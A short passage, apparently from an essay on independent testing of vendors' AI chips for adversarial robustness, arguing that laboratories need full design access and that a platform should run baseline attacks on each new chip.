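Testing by an independent laboratory makes sense when the vendor won't show the design to anyone else. Bronchain and Standaert's results suggest that the laboratory should get the complete design, since a test without it could miss the best attack. The laboratory could still publish its attack code, the limits it set on the attacker and the robust accuracy of each chip without revealing how the circuits work.

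The platform's operator also needs to run a standard set of baseline attacks on every new chip. RobustML, an earlier website that collected claims about defences, relied entirely on volunteers to test those claims, and Croce and colleagues say too few did. If a vendor refuses to expose layer values on its newest chip, it could expose them on the previous generation, where it has fewer secrets to protect.
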